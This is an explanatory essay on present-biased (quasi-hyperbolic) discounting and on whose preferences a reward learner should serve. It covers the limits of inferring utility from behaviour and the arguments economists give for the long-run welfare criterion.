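# Choosing the welfare-relevant self when inverting a quasi-hyperbolic model of behavior

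## What does a learner hold once it has fitted a present-biased model?

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a model of someone who gives extra weight to the present and therefore makes plans and later drops them, such as a diet that will start on Monday. Economists have used the model since the 1990s to study saving, addiction and procrastination. Machine learning researchers have since started to use models of this kind to infer people's preferences from their recorded behavior. They then give those preferences to a program that recommends things to the person or acts on the person's behalf.

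A person who overweights the present wants one thing on Sunday evening and another on Monday morning. A model fitted to that person's behavior can account for both wishes exactly, but somebody still has to decide which one the program should serve. Economists dispute the same question in terms of welfare. If a person's preferences shift predictably from day to day, which day's preferences determine whether the person is better off?

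### Discounting, with and without a bias toward now

To discount is to give a later benefit or cost less weight than the same benefit or cost today. Economists usually assume that people discount exponentially, so that each period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, a number at or a little below 1. Write u(t) for per-period utility, the utility of what happens in period t before any discounting. An exponential discounter at time t then ranks possible futures by

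u(t) + δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + ...

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the paper that began this literature, Strotz (1956) worked out when a person will stick to a plan. Suppose someone makes the best plan for spending a fixed sum over several years and reconsiders it each morning. If the weight on a date depends on how far off it is, the person will keep confirming the plan only under steady discounting, where that weight shrinks by the same proportion with each step of distance. Under any other pattern, the best plan changes from one day to the next merely because a day has passed.

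Most people do not seem to be steady in this way. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. They expect that nearly everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that when April 1 arrived, most people would put the job off and accept the extra hour. They present this as common experience, though many psychology experiments on animals and people had by then pointed the same way.

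*Present Bias*, a survey by O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), shows with a short calculation that a smaller δ cannot explain impatience that is noticeable over a single day. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares 1 percent less about tomorrow than about today cares only 0.99 to the power 365, or about 2.6 percent, as much about a day one year away, and nobody is that indifferent to next year.

The (β, δ) model puts it in one extra parameter. The person at time t maximizes

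u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + ...]

where β lies between 0 and 1. The weights on today, tomorrow and the day after run 1, βδ, βδ²: one abrupt drop between now and everything later, then a steady decline. At β = 1 the formula turns back into exponential discounting. Below 1 the person has a present bias, an extra weight on the immediate period, and the further β falls the stronger the bias.

With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, a person considering the unpleasant job in February halves both versions, because both lie in the future, and prefers the seven hours (3.5 against 4). On April 1 the seven hours count in full while the eight count as four, so the person waits. Any β below 7/8 produces the same reversal.

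Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, used the formula to model generations, each of which cares about its own consumption and, somewhat less, about that of its descendants. Their benchmark of "perfect altruism" was the case β = 1, in which a generation favors itself over its children no more strongly than it favors its children over its grandchildren. In the 1990s the economist David Laibson applied the formula to one person's choices over time. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), he calls it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had proposed, while keeping most of the algebraic simplicity of the exponential version.

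Applying the formula to one person instead of a series of generations changes how β can be interpreted. A selfish generation has real interests of its own, so nobody would call its β an error in reasoning. It is much less clear whether β is an error when it describes one person, even though the formula is identical.

### One person, many selves

Economists who use the model treat a person as a series of decision-makers, called selves. Strotz had earlier written that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." Each self is the person at one date, with that date's preferences over the present and the future, and the acting self is the one making the current choice. Laibson models lifetime saving as a game in which each self controls one period's spending and must consider what later selves will do.

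A person whose present and future selves disagree has a reason to make commitments, which are choices made now that remove or penalize options for later selves. Strotz's epigraph has Odysseus asking his crew to bind him hard and fast. Strotz also admitted to taking his university salary in twelve installments when he could have had it in nine and earned the interest. Laibson points to assets that are hard to cash in, such as pensions and houses. These made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994, though people also own houses for many other reasons.

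Only someone who expects to be present-biased will act in advance to limit it, so the model needs a further assumption about foresight. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) introduced the symbol β̂ for believed present bias, the β that a person expects their future selves to have. A naive person expects to have no present bias in the future (β̂ = 1), a sophisticated person expects the true amount (β̂ = β), and a partially naive person expects some, but less than the true amount. For simplicity, the definition assumes that the person is certain of β̂ and believes that all their later selves will share this belief.

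The two economists think that most people are partly aware of their present bias and partly naive about it. People who join Christmas savings clubs evidently distrust their later selves, while many smokers are sure they will have the willpower to quit tomorrow.

The textbook chapter *Sophisticated present bias* says that a naive person plans forward from today, while a sophisticated one, who foresees their own present bias, plans backward from the last date. Its example is a library fine that is $10 if paid today, $15 next week or $25 the week after, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

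- The naive borrower weighs the three as 10, 7.5 and 12.5, and resolves to pay next week. Next week the choice is 15 against 12.5, so the borrower waits again and pays $25.
- The sophisticated borrower starts from next week's choice, sees that next week's self will put the payment off, and concludes that the real options are $10 now or $25 later. This borrower pays today.

Foresight can hurt when people are choosing when to enjoy something rather than when to pay a bill. Suppose the same two people can each see one film, worth 6 today, 10 next week or 16 in two weeks. The naive one plans to wait for the best film, but gives in after a week and gets 10. The sophisticated one knows that they would give in next week, so they compare 6 now with 10 next week, which counts as only 5 today, and see the worst film immediately.

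### Reading preferences off behavior

A reward learner is a program that uses a person's behavior to infer what they want, so that an artificial agent can pursue it. The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward, a score attached to outcomes, that would explain the behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward and searching for behavior that earns a high score. If someone walks past two cafes every morning to reach a third, inverse reinforcement learning will find rewards that make the third cafe worth the walk.

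To infer preferences from behavior, a learner needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce behavior. The usual assumption is that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that human errors are not random. Their example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that treats the smoking as the best choice plus noise may predict future smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

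They therefore wrote small programs that simulate planners with false beliefs or inconsistent discounting, some naive and some sophisticated. Given a record of actions, their learner infers the most probable combinations of utilities, discounting and planner type. They used a hyperbolic curve instead of β and δ, but the same logic applies. In one test, a simulated diner chose a donut shop on two trips and a vegetarian cafe on the third. A learner that assumed consistent planning inferred a taste for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. The learner that allowed for temptation instead gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe, a weak lean that is appropriate after only three meals.

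When Evans and colleagues call the cafe "preferred", they mean that it offers more total utility before discounting. A diner standing next to the donut shop ranks the two the other way round, and the fitted model represents that ranking just as accurately. Reporting the undiscounted total as the preference is sensible, but that choice did not come from the data on the diner's three trips.

### A gym membership

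A smaller example shows the gap. A gym membership costs 1 on day 0. Exercise requires effort of 8 on day 1 and brings a health benefit of 12 on day 2. Let β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

On day 0 the person values buying and then exercising at −1 + ½(−8 + 12) = 1, which is better than doing nothing. On day 1 the effort is immediate and the benefit is still a day away, so exercising is worth −8 + ½(12) = −2, and the person doesn't do it.

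A naive person expects their future self to weigh the effort of 8 against the full benefit of 12, so they buy the membership and then stay home. A sophisticated person foresees staying home and does not buy, because the 1 spent on the membership would be wasted. A partially naive person's choice depends on whether β̂ is above or below 2/3, the value at which they expect the effort to equal the discounted benefit (12β̂ = 8). Above 2/3 they buy and stay home, and below it they do not buy.

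Both the naive and the sophisticated person would exercise if they were committed to it, and in both cases self 0 values exercising under that commitment at 1. The sophisticated person would give up as much as 1 extra to be committed, while the naive person thinks the commitment is unnecessary. A penalty for skipping would be enough if it made self 1 lose more than 2 immediately.

The table gives the value of each path to each self, counting only that self's day and the days after it. The last column is long-run utility, the sum of per-period utilities discounted by δ alone.

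| Path | Self 0 | Self 1 | Self 2 | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 1 | −2 | 12 | 3 |
| Buy and stay home | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 health club members over three years and found that those on a flat monthly fee went so rarely that they paid more than $17 per visit, when they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. This fits naivety but doesn't prove it, because a flat fee makes each further visit free and might appeal to someone who wants a push to go.

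In the inverse problem, a learner watches someone buy the membership and stay home. If its observation model assumes a consistent planner, no utilities can explain both acts, and it must treat one as a mistake. If it assumes a naive planner with β = 1/2, it can explain both. With the benefit at 12, any effort cost between 6 and 10 fits, because below 6 the person would have gone and above 10 they would not have bought the membership. How far behavior can narrow such ranges is itself a hard problem. Suppose, generously, that the learner has solved it and has the exact u, β, δ and β̂.

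On the morning of day 1, the person has paid and the program has to decide whether to order a car to the gym. Staying home ranks higher by self 1's utility (0 against −2), but going ranks higher by long-run utility (3 against −1). Two programs with the same four fitted quantities could therefore do opposite things. They would also predict the same behavior from the person in every situation, so even a longer record of the person's unaided choices could not show that either had picked the wrong ranking. The fitted model includes a number for how heavily the person weighs the present, but it doesn't determine whether that weight is a mistake to correct or a preference to respect.

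Economists who estimate these models on real people add the welfare judgment themselves, and the careful ones say so. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members forecast their visits over four weeks and stated what they would pay for a cash reward per visit. The researchers then assigned rewards at random and recorded attendance. Forecasts that exceed attendance suggest naivety. Willingness to pay more for a reward than one expects to collect from it suggests a wish to change one's own later behavior.

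The fitted averages were β = 0.55, a believed β of 0.84, and a delayed benefit of $9.66 per visit, so the typical member foresaw only about a third of their own bias. From these estimates, Carrera and colleagues calculated that people who signed a contract to come at least twelve times or forfeit $80 lost an average of $18.69 each. They state that the loss holds "under the long-run criterion", which ranks outcomes for a person by their long-run utility. They chose this criterion rather than estimating it from the data.

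Strotz first asked at which date a person should have sovereignty over their own life, but he called the ethical issues "basically unanswered if not unanswerable". Almost sixty years later, O'Donoghue and Rabin, who favor long-run utility, still reported no agreed welfare criterion.

The program has five main options for what to output. It could output the acting self's utility, with β left in, and so help whoever is choosing to get what they want at that moment. It could set β to 1 and output long-run utility. It could apply the Pareto criterion across selves, which ranks one path above another only if no self is worse off and at least one is better off, and leaves all other pairs unranked. It could add up the selves' utilities, so that self 1's −2 and self 2's 12 go into the same total. Or it could set the fitted utilities aside and use the choices directly, counting x as better than y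 only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

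## How much of the person's utility can behavior pin down?

The two programs that reached different decisions about the car to the gym each started with the person's exact per-period utility, present bias, discount factor and beliefs about their later selves. A real learner has only a record of behavior. If several utility functions fit that record and imply different answers about whether exercise is worth it in the long run, a program that adopts the long-run criterion still can't determine whether to order the car.

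### Inferring tastes and temptation together

Evans and colleagues made an early attempt to infer everything at once. Their simulated diners walk to a meal through a grid town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some one step later, so a donut can be tempting up close but worse overall. At each step the diner picks a direction with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). When α is 0, every move is random, and when α is high, the diner almost always takes the step that looks best at that moment.

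Alice, a naive diner, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and gives in to the temptation to stop for a donut. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

The learner starts by treating all combinations of utilities, discount rate, α, planner type and beliefs about which restaurants are open as equally probable, within bounds, then shifts probability toward those that make the observed walk likely. From Alice's walk it inferred that she was either very erratic or naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she stopped at the donut shop. Beth's walk constrained the cafe's utility and her discount rate jointly, because someone who loved the cafe and discounted only mildly could have taken the short route safely. If the noodle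 shop was closed and Beth might not have known, she could also have been heading there.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same walks to people. They offered a set of explanations to 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the cafe on two earlier trips, and the favorites were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Another 71 people, who hadn't seen those trips, wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences outranked temptation, both in their answers and in the learner's. In the three-trip test, the learner had put the probability that the diner preferred the cafe at 0.59, and 54 percent of 50 people, give or take 7 points, agreed that the diner preferred it.

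That is close to an even split. It shows that the learner's guesses are plausible to people, not that they are correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment among their priorities for further work.

Later researchers have used far more data and richer models of planning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method infers one reward per task and how many steps ahead people look in each situation. On episodes held out from training, it predicted the next action correctly 64.7 percent of the time in the road task and 71.8 percent in the highway task, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

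These are real gains in prediction. But Kim and colleagues also point out that different combinations of reward and planning process can produce the same behavior, so better prediction doesn't necessarily bring a learner closer to what people value.

### Different rewards, identical behavior

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that even a record much longer than three walks would not settle what the person's utility is. They assumed that the learner knew the exact probability of every action in every state, the correct discount function and the correct observation model, and asked which reward functions (their term for per-period utility) would still fit the behavior.

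Inferring a person's utility from their behavior first requires defining their policy, or rule for choosing actions, when their preferences shift over time. The policy can be naive, sophisticated or resolute. Under the resolute policy, the person makes the best plan as judged from the start and sticks to it whatever they later want.

Their example is also a gym membership, but it uses a hyperbolic discount curve instead of β and δ. The naive and sophisticated people behave as they did in the earlier example, while the resolute person joins and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three do the same thing.

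Skalse and Abate add random slips to each kind of policy, with the same formula that Evans and colleagues used. They write β for the noise parameter, which has nothing to do with present bias, so α is the safer letter. Let Q(s, a) be the value that the acting self puts on action a in state s, counting whatever they expect to do afterward. By Theorem 6 (for sophisticated people) and Theorem 7 (for naive ones), two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when

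Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ that depends on the state alone. The reason is that choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the options in a state. Making every option in a state better or worse by the same amount leaves no trace in behavior. Any Φ will do, because Skalse and Abate show how to build a matching reward by working backward from the final period. The learner therefore has one number per state that it can set freely.

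For a person who discounts exponentially, this freedom does little harm, because all the rewards that fit have the same optimal policy in that environment. The harm comes when the learner fits the reward under one discount function and optimizes it under another, as the long-run criterion requires.

Theorem 8 shows that for any two discount functions that differ at some delay the environment allows, there is some environment in which the fitted reward is too ambiguous to yield the right behavior under the second function. Such environments could still be rare, but Theorem 9 rules this out in most cases. It applies to every episodic environment (one in which every episode ends within a set number of steps) that is non-trivial, meaning that the person's actions can change the probability of reaching at least one state before the end. It requires only that the two discount functions have different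 ratios d(1)/d(0), where d(t) is the weight on a reward t periods away.

In the (β, δ) model, a person weights next-period reward by βδ relative to current reward, while their long-run utility weights it by δ. Because these weights differ when β is below 1, for any present-biased person, naive or sophisticated, in any non-trivial episodic environment, some other reward function fits their behavior exactly as well as the true one but has a different long-run optimal policy.

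The proof offsets a change in one period's reward with a change in the next. For a state that the person can choose to enter, it adds x to the reward for entering and subtracts x/(βδ) from the reward for every way of leaving.

- The self who decides whether to enter gains x now and loses x/(βδ) next period, which they weigh at βδ. The net change is zero.
- The self inside the state finds every option worse by the same amount, so their choice doesn't change either.
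- Long-run utility changes by x − δ · x/(βδ) = −x(1 − β)/β. With β = 1/2 that is −x, so a large enough x, positive or negative, can overturn any long-run ranking.

Skalse and Abate make the trade at a state that the person cannot reach from any other state they can influence, so that earlier choices don't change. A learner could also make the trade later, as long as it adjusts the earlier rewards to match.

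### Two members of the same gym

The gym member from the earlier example, A, is naive, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Joining costs 1, the effort of exercising costs 8, and the benefit is worth 12. We construct a second member, B, by making the trade at the moment of exercising with x = 5. The effort cost falls from 8 to 3, and the benefit falls by 5/(1/2) = 10, from 12 to 2. We then set the reward for joining so that self 0 is exactly as keen to join as before.

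| | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining, day 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising, day 1 | −8 | −3 |
| Health benefit, day 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Value of joining to self 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising to self 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Long-run utility of exercising, from day 1 on | 4 | −1 |

A values the health benefit but fails to follow through. B likes having joined a gym but gets so little out of exercise that skipping it is the right decision even by long-run utility. With the same α, they join and skip with the same probabilities, so no number of observations of this choice could distinguish them. Under the long-run criterion, the program should send the car for A but not for B.

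One can object that Theorem 9 treats all reward functions as equally admissible, including absurd ones, such as a person hating their own living room by exactly the amount that makes the equations balance. A Bayesian learner like that of Evans and colleagues would give such rewards a low prior probability. The objection is fair, and in practice such a prior helps a lot. But the long-run part of the answer then comes from the prior, and once there are enough observations to learn the policy, more would not change it. Moreover, B is not absurd, since plenty of people enjoy signing up for things.

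Behavior identifies the acting self's ranking more reliably, since self 1 values exercise at −2 in both columns. A program that served the acting self could act correctly here without knowing whether the person was A or B. This makes the acting self's utility easier to infer in a familiar setting, but it doesn't show that a program should serve that self. The advantage can also disappear in a new setting. If the health benefit arrived on the same day as the effort, A would value exercising at 12 − 8 = 4 and B at 2 − 3 = −1, so the acting selves would disagree too.

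### When the present bias is unknown as well

Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the discount function, but normally the learner has to infer that too. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) consider sophisticated people who face a sequence of choices. They prove that, once the learner has set the utility of one reference action to zero, exactly one utility function fits for any pattern of choice probabilities and any β and δ. A learner that assumed β = 1 would therefore fit a strongly present-biased person's choices perfectly but infer the wrong utilities.

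That proof lets utility vary freely across periods and situations, but it seems reasonable to allow less variation for a task with a deadline. Procrastination is the textbook symptom of present bias, so perhaps one can infer the bias from when people file their taxes.

*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) shows that the timing of a task doesn't identify β or δ when the analyst doesn't know the distribution of payoffs. In the paper's model, a person has several days to do a task, and the net payoff from doing it is drawn afresh each day from the same distribution, which the person knows. The analyst sees only the exact probability that the person does the task on each day, given that they haven't done it yet. Whatever the person's β, δ and β̂, these probabilities never fall as the deadline approaches. If the person is sophisticated or fully naive,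 any sequence of probabilities that never falls is also consistent with any β and δ, given a suitable payoff distribution.

A person may delay a task without being present-biased, because tomorrow might be a better day for it. The value of waiting depends on how much the payoffs vary, and the analyst can offset any change in β by assuming a different amount of variation.

In an example from Heidhues and Strack, people have ten days to pay a parking fine before it goes up by $5. One person is time-consistent and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.7, and the hassle of paying follows a different log-normal distribution for each. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than one percentage point on every day, and both pay on the last day with a probability just above 50 percent. The parameters imply a median hassle of about $2.70 for the consistent person and $1 for the present-biased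 one. A learner that assumed the wrong β would therefore misjudge how unpleasant the person finds the task by nearly a factor of three.

Analysts can fill the gap by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution, but that assumption then determines the result. Heidhues and Strack consider a time-consistent person whose payoffs are uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose the analyst knows the mean, the standard deviation and δ. If the analyst wrongly assumes a normal, logistic or extreme-value distribution, the estimate of β ranges from 0.56 to 0.82, when the true value is 1. Some of the wrong models fit so closely that a finite sample would not reveal the error.

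More kinds of data would help pin down the person's utility. In one example, a sophisticated person with β = 1/8 and δ = 1 has three days to do a pleasant task. On any day it is worth 3/2 with probability 3/4, and 1/4 otherwise. On day 2, waiting is worth only about 0.15 to the acting self, so the person takes even the small payoff. A tax of 1/8 on doing the task on any day lowers the small payoff to 0.125 and the value of waiting to about 0.13, so the person waits when the payoff is small. From the view of day 1, before any discounting, the expected payoff from the later days rises from about 1.19 to 1.30, even after the tax.

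This person would pay to have all their payoffs reduced. Someone who expects to be time-consistent never would, so willingness to pay shows that the person foresees a self-control problem. Unwillingness to pay proves little about β, because a naive person with the same β would see no reason to pay. Unwillingness to accept an earlier deadline is also uninformative, because nobody in this model wants one, however present-biased or sophisticated they are.

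Heidhues and Strack also consider an analyst who can see how much the person would pay each day to keep the task open or, in the case of taxes, to have someone else file them at once. This amount should fall quickly as the days run out if the person is waiting for a better draw, and more slowly if they are putting off the task because of present bias. For a sophisticated person whose utility is linear in money, these data yield exact bounds on β and δ. In their example, five days of data barely narrowed the range of possible values for β, while twenty days left only a small range, provided that the analyst already knew that δ was 1.

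### When a changed plan is evidence

Broken plans seem to be more direct evidence than tasks done late. Someone who chooses fruit for next week but takes chocolate when the time comes may have inconsistent preferences. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth stayed with a healthy one when the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again.

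*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that a time-consistent person could also plan to eat a healthy snack and then switch to an unhealthy one. Suppose that on four days out of five someone prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and that on the fifth they feel overfed and prefer the healthy one by 5. A week ahead, not knowing which kind of day it will be, they should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 is above zero. On the day itself, they will switch to the unhealthy snack 80 percent of the time, with no present bias.

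Strack and Taubinsky ask in general when revised plans can rule out a time-consistent person who learns something new between the plan and the choice. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as shares of work to do today, and the person always has one favorite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose also that the analyst knows the person's whole advance ranking. Then the analyst can reject consistency only if there are two options that the person ranks one way in advance and the other way every time, not just nearly always, when the moment comes. They report that patterns this extreme are rare in actual data.

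Estimates of β from revised plans are fragile for the same reason. In another of their examples, someone plans to split a job equally between two days. On the first day, they put off either 5/7 or 1/3 of the job, with equal probability. If they learn how costly each day's work is only when that day arrives, the data imply β = 2/3, a clear present bias. If they learn it a day ahead, the same data imply β = 1.2, a bias toward the future. An information pattern between the two gives β = 1. The analyst sees the shares of work but not when the person learned the costs.

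If present bias is a stable trait, a person should revise their plans in much the same way each time. Strack and Taubinsky looked at repeated revisions by the same people and found that stable differences between individuals explained only a small fraction of the variance. Changing circumstances seem to matter a great deal.

They do describe a design that works. Researchers ask people, both in advance and on the day, how much of some other good they would need in return for doing the task. The value of that good shouldn't depend on how the day is going, and money that arrives much later is a plausible candidate. Suppose a person asks in advance for $10, payable next month, to do an hour of dull work, and on the day asks for $20 on average, also payable next month. In advance, both the work and the money are in the future, so β cancels out. On the day, only the money is in the future, so β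 applies to it alone. With utility linear in money, β is 10/20 = 1/2, and random good and bad days average out.

### What narrows the range

This problem also arises outside discounting. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on confirmation bias in people who use AI systems, shows that a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one, so passive observation cannot tell them apart. The way to tell members A and B apart is also to observe them facing a different choice.

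Changing the environment is the most direct way to tell A from B. If the benefit came on the same day as the effort, A would go to the gym and B would stay home. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if environments differ enough in where actions lead, what the learner infers will transfer to a new environment, even when the reward remains partly undetermined. Such results need care here because much of the literature on ambiguous rewards, including work by Cao and colleagues on combining environments, assumes exponential discounting, as Skalse and Abate note. The approach is also limited in practice, because nobody can make the health benefits of exercise arrive by the evening, and a cash prize for going would measure how the person values cash instead.

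Commitment choices are more practical. If A and B were sophisticated, neither would join under ordinary terms, and joining would lower each one's utility by 1. If both were instead offered a contract that binds them to exercise, A would sign because it is still worth 1 to A's self 0, and B would refuse because it is worth −1 + ½(−3 + 2) = −1.5 to B's. Strack and Taubinsky find that accepting a commitment, unlike revising a plan, is enough to reject time consistency. But this evidence is too coarse to give a value for β, and it can overstate or understate how common inconsistency is. Abbring and colleagues also regard a person's willingness to restrict their own future options as more promising evidence than the kind they analyze, though they knew of no formal method that used it with this type of choice data.

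The trade from Theorem 9 is possible even here. Once the contract is part of the environment, a learner could suppose that A gets a thrill from signing and is miserable the next day as a result. The learner must assume that signing a form brings no utility of its own to conclude that A's long-run interest lies in exercise. This mild assumption is a good example of how a little knowledge about u can let the learner infer much more.

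Abbring and colleagues formalize a different piece of such knowledge, in which the learner knows two situations where an option gives the same utility today but leads to different futures. Any difference in how often the person picks it must then come from how much they care about the future. In the margarine market, for example, the pleasure of one brand today shouldn't depend on the price of its rivals, though those prices do help predict next week's. Two suitable equalities of this kind generally narrow the possible pairs of β and δ to a finite set.

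β and δ can be hard to estimate separately. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people over three periods with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates of β and δ were scattered along the curve on which their product is 0.4. The product itself was estimated well, and a model with no present bias fitted the data with a discount factor of 0.40. The product βδ governs the acting self's trade-off between this period and the next, but the long-run criterion needs δ alone, so it depends on the poorly estimated split between β and δ. Their method also relies on the person being sophisticated, and they say that it doesn't readily extend to naive people.

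A learner could also study people on tasks where it already knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on such tasks and training a program to infer reward directly from behavior. For a present-biased person, the tasks might be simple jobs with known payments on known dates. What the program learns from them would help with the gym only if the person is as biased about exercise as about paid work.

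Researchers often get a unique answer more simply, by fixing part of the utility function in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of an outside option that can reasonably be assumed to give no immediate reward. For the gym, that option is staying home, which already counts as zero for both A and B, so the assumption doesn't separate them. Setting something to zero on day 2 as well would separate them, but the only thing that happens on day 2 is the health benefit, and its size is what we are trying to determine. Abbring and colleagues warn that choice data cannot reject a normalization of this kind, even though the choice of normalization changes the model's predictions for many untried interventions.

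## Why do economists usually pick the long-run self?

Suppose the learner has got past these problems and knows the person's u, β and δ. Economists who reach this point usually set β to 1, and O'Donoghue and Rabin explain why with an imaginary date. They add a period before the first real one, in which the person has no decision to make, and judge every outcome from there. If the first real period is day 0, the person in the imaginary period values a path at

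β[δu(0) + δ²u(1) + δ³u(2) + ...]

When all the consequences of a choice lie in the future, β multiplies the whole sum of discounted utilities, so it can't change which of two paths ranks higher. The person therefore ranks them by long-run utility.

A learner that adopts the long-run criterion therefore outputs u and δ, and uses β only to predict what the person will do. In the gym example, it orders the car.

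Economists who studied saving around 1980 compared plans by the Pareto criterion rather than by long-run utility, and some economists doubted that anyone should do welfare analysis on inconsistent preferences at all. O'Donoghue and Rabin called the Pareto criterion "too strong" in 1999, because it often leaves two plans unranked when nearly every self much prefers one and a single self prefers the other. In their 2015 survey, they conjectured that economists would come to see long-run utility as the best single criterion.

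### Thirty selves against one

Before day 30, a person comparing day 30 with day 31 applies β to both, so day 31 gets δ times the weight of day 30. On day 30, β applies only to day 31, and the ratio drops to βδ. The thirty selves from day 0 to day 29 therefore agree about the trade-off, and only the day-30 self disagrees.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, put this more strongly, describing present bias as a preference for immediate gratification that people "disagree with at every other moment of their lives." That goes a little beyond the model, because those other moments include the days after day 30, when selves in the usual version of the model care only about what day 30 left them with. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that choices can't test this or any other assumption about how people value their past, since nobody gets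 to choose their past.

The thirty-to-one argument relies on what Bernheim and Rangel call a "preponderance criterion", under which the option a person usually picks counts as better, despite rare opposite choices. They see two problems with this criterion.

One problem with choosing the welfare-relevant self by counting is that the result depends on what gets counted. Counting dates favors the long-run self, but counting the situations people actually meet could favor the acting self. A gym member, for example, decides every day whether to go that day but may plan next month's visits only once in a while. There is also no natural total of situations, because varying the circumstances of a choice creates as many as anyone likes.

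The other problem is that people may judge best in a rare situation. Perhaps they understand a need most accurately when they feel it, in which case the day-30 self, the only one that disagrees, is the best informed.

The thirty votes are also less independent than they look. All of those selves have both the cost and the benefit still ahead of them, so the formula assigns them the same preference. Counting them adds little to the fact that people see a trade-off differently from a distance, and an argument for the long-run criterion still has to give a reason to trust the distant view.

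### Regret and paid restraint

One reason is that people seem to agree with their own long-run preferences. Gruber and Koszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, collect evidence of this from smoking. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent expected not to be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72 percent of those who expected to continue.

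Some smokers also set up penalties for lapsing. They bet with friends that they will quit, or tell people they are quitting so that smoking becomes embarrassing. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A time-consistent person has no reason to use a device that only makes smoking less pleasant.

This is good evidence that many smokers' preferences conflict over time, but weaker evidence about which preferences should determine their welfare. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting people choose which of their choices should count. But people have to make that choice before the moment of temptation, so it reflects the earlier self's preferences. A paid commitment is the same kind of choice. It shows that the earlier self cares enough to pay, but the later self might have paid to be released.

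In the 2015 survey, O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn against interpreting too much behavior as commitment. People who keep buying snacks in small, expensive packages may be rationing themselves, or they may predict each time that they won't want many. People may put money into hard-to-cash-in assets for the higher returns.

Regret has a similar weakness. The self who regrets a cigarette has already had the pleasure and faces only the harm, so this self is no more neutral than the one who lit it. The planning self has a better claim to neutrality because both the pleasure and the harm are still ahead. This seems to be the strongest argument for the long-run criterion, but it assumes that distance in time removes a distortion without also dulling the person's sense of what the pleasure is worth.

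Gruber and Koszegi cite evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's choices. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan matched survey answers about well-being to cigarette taxes, and found that higher taxes went with higher reported well-being among smokers but not among other people. If smokers were doing what was best for them, a higher price should have made them worse off. The finding suggests that the long-run criterion is about right for smoking, though smoking is an unusually favorable case because the pleasure is brief and the harm severe.

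### Reading β as an error

Economists can also defend the criterion by treating β as a mistake, as George Akerlof did in a 1991 paper on procrastination. In his account, today's costs are salient, so people give them more weight than their true preferences warrant.

An illusion about costs is part of how preferences produce behavior, so a learner should include β in its observation model but not in the preferences it outputs. If β were a real preference for the present, it would belong in the output.

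It is hard to find evidence of the illusion other than the disagreement itself. If the only sign that self 1 has misjudged the effort of exercise is that self 0 saw it differently, then the disagreement is equally a sign that self 0 misjudged it. The theory of error then depends on counting how many selves hold each view, and has the same problems as that approach.

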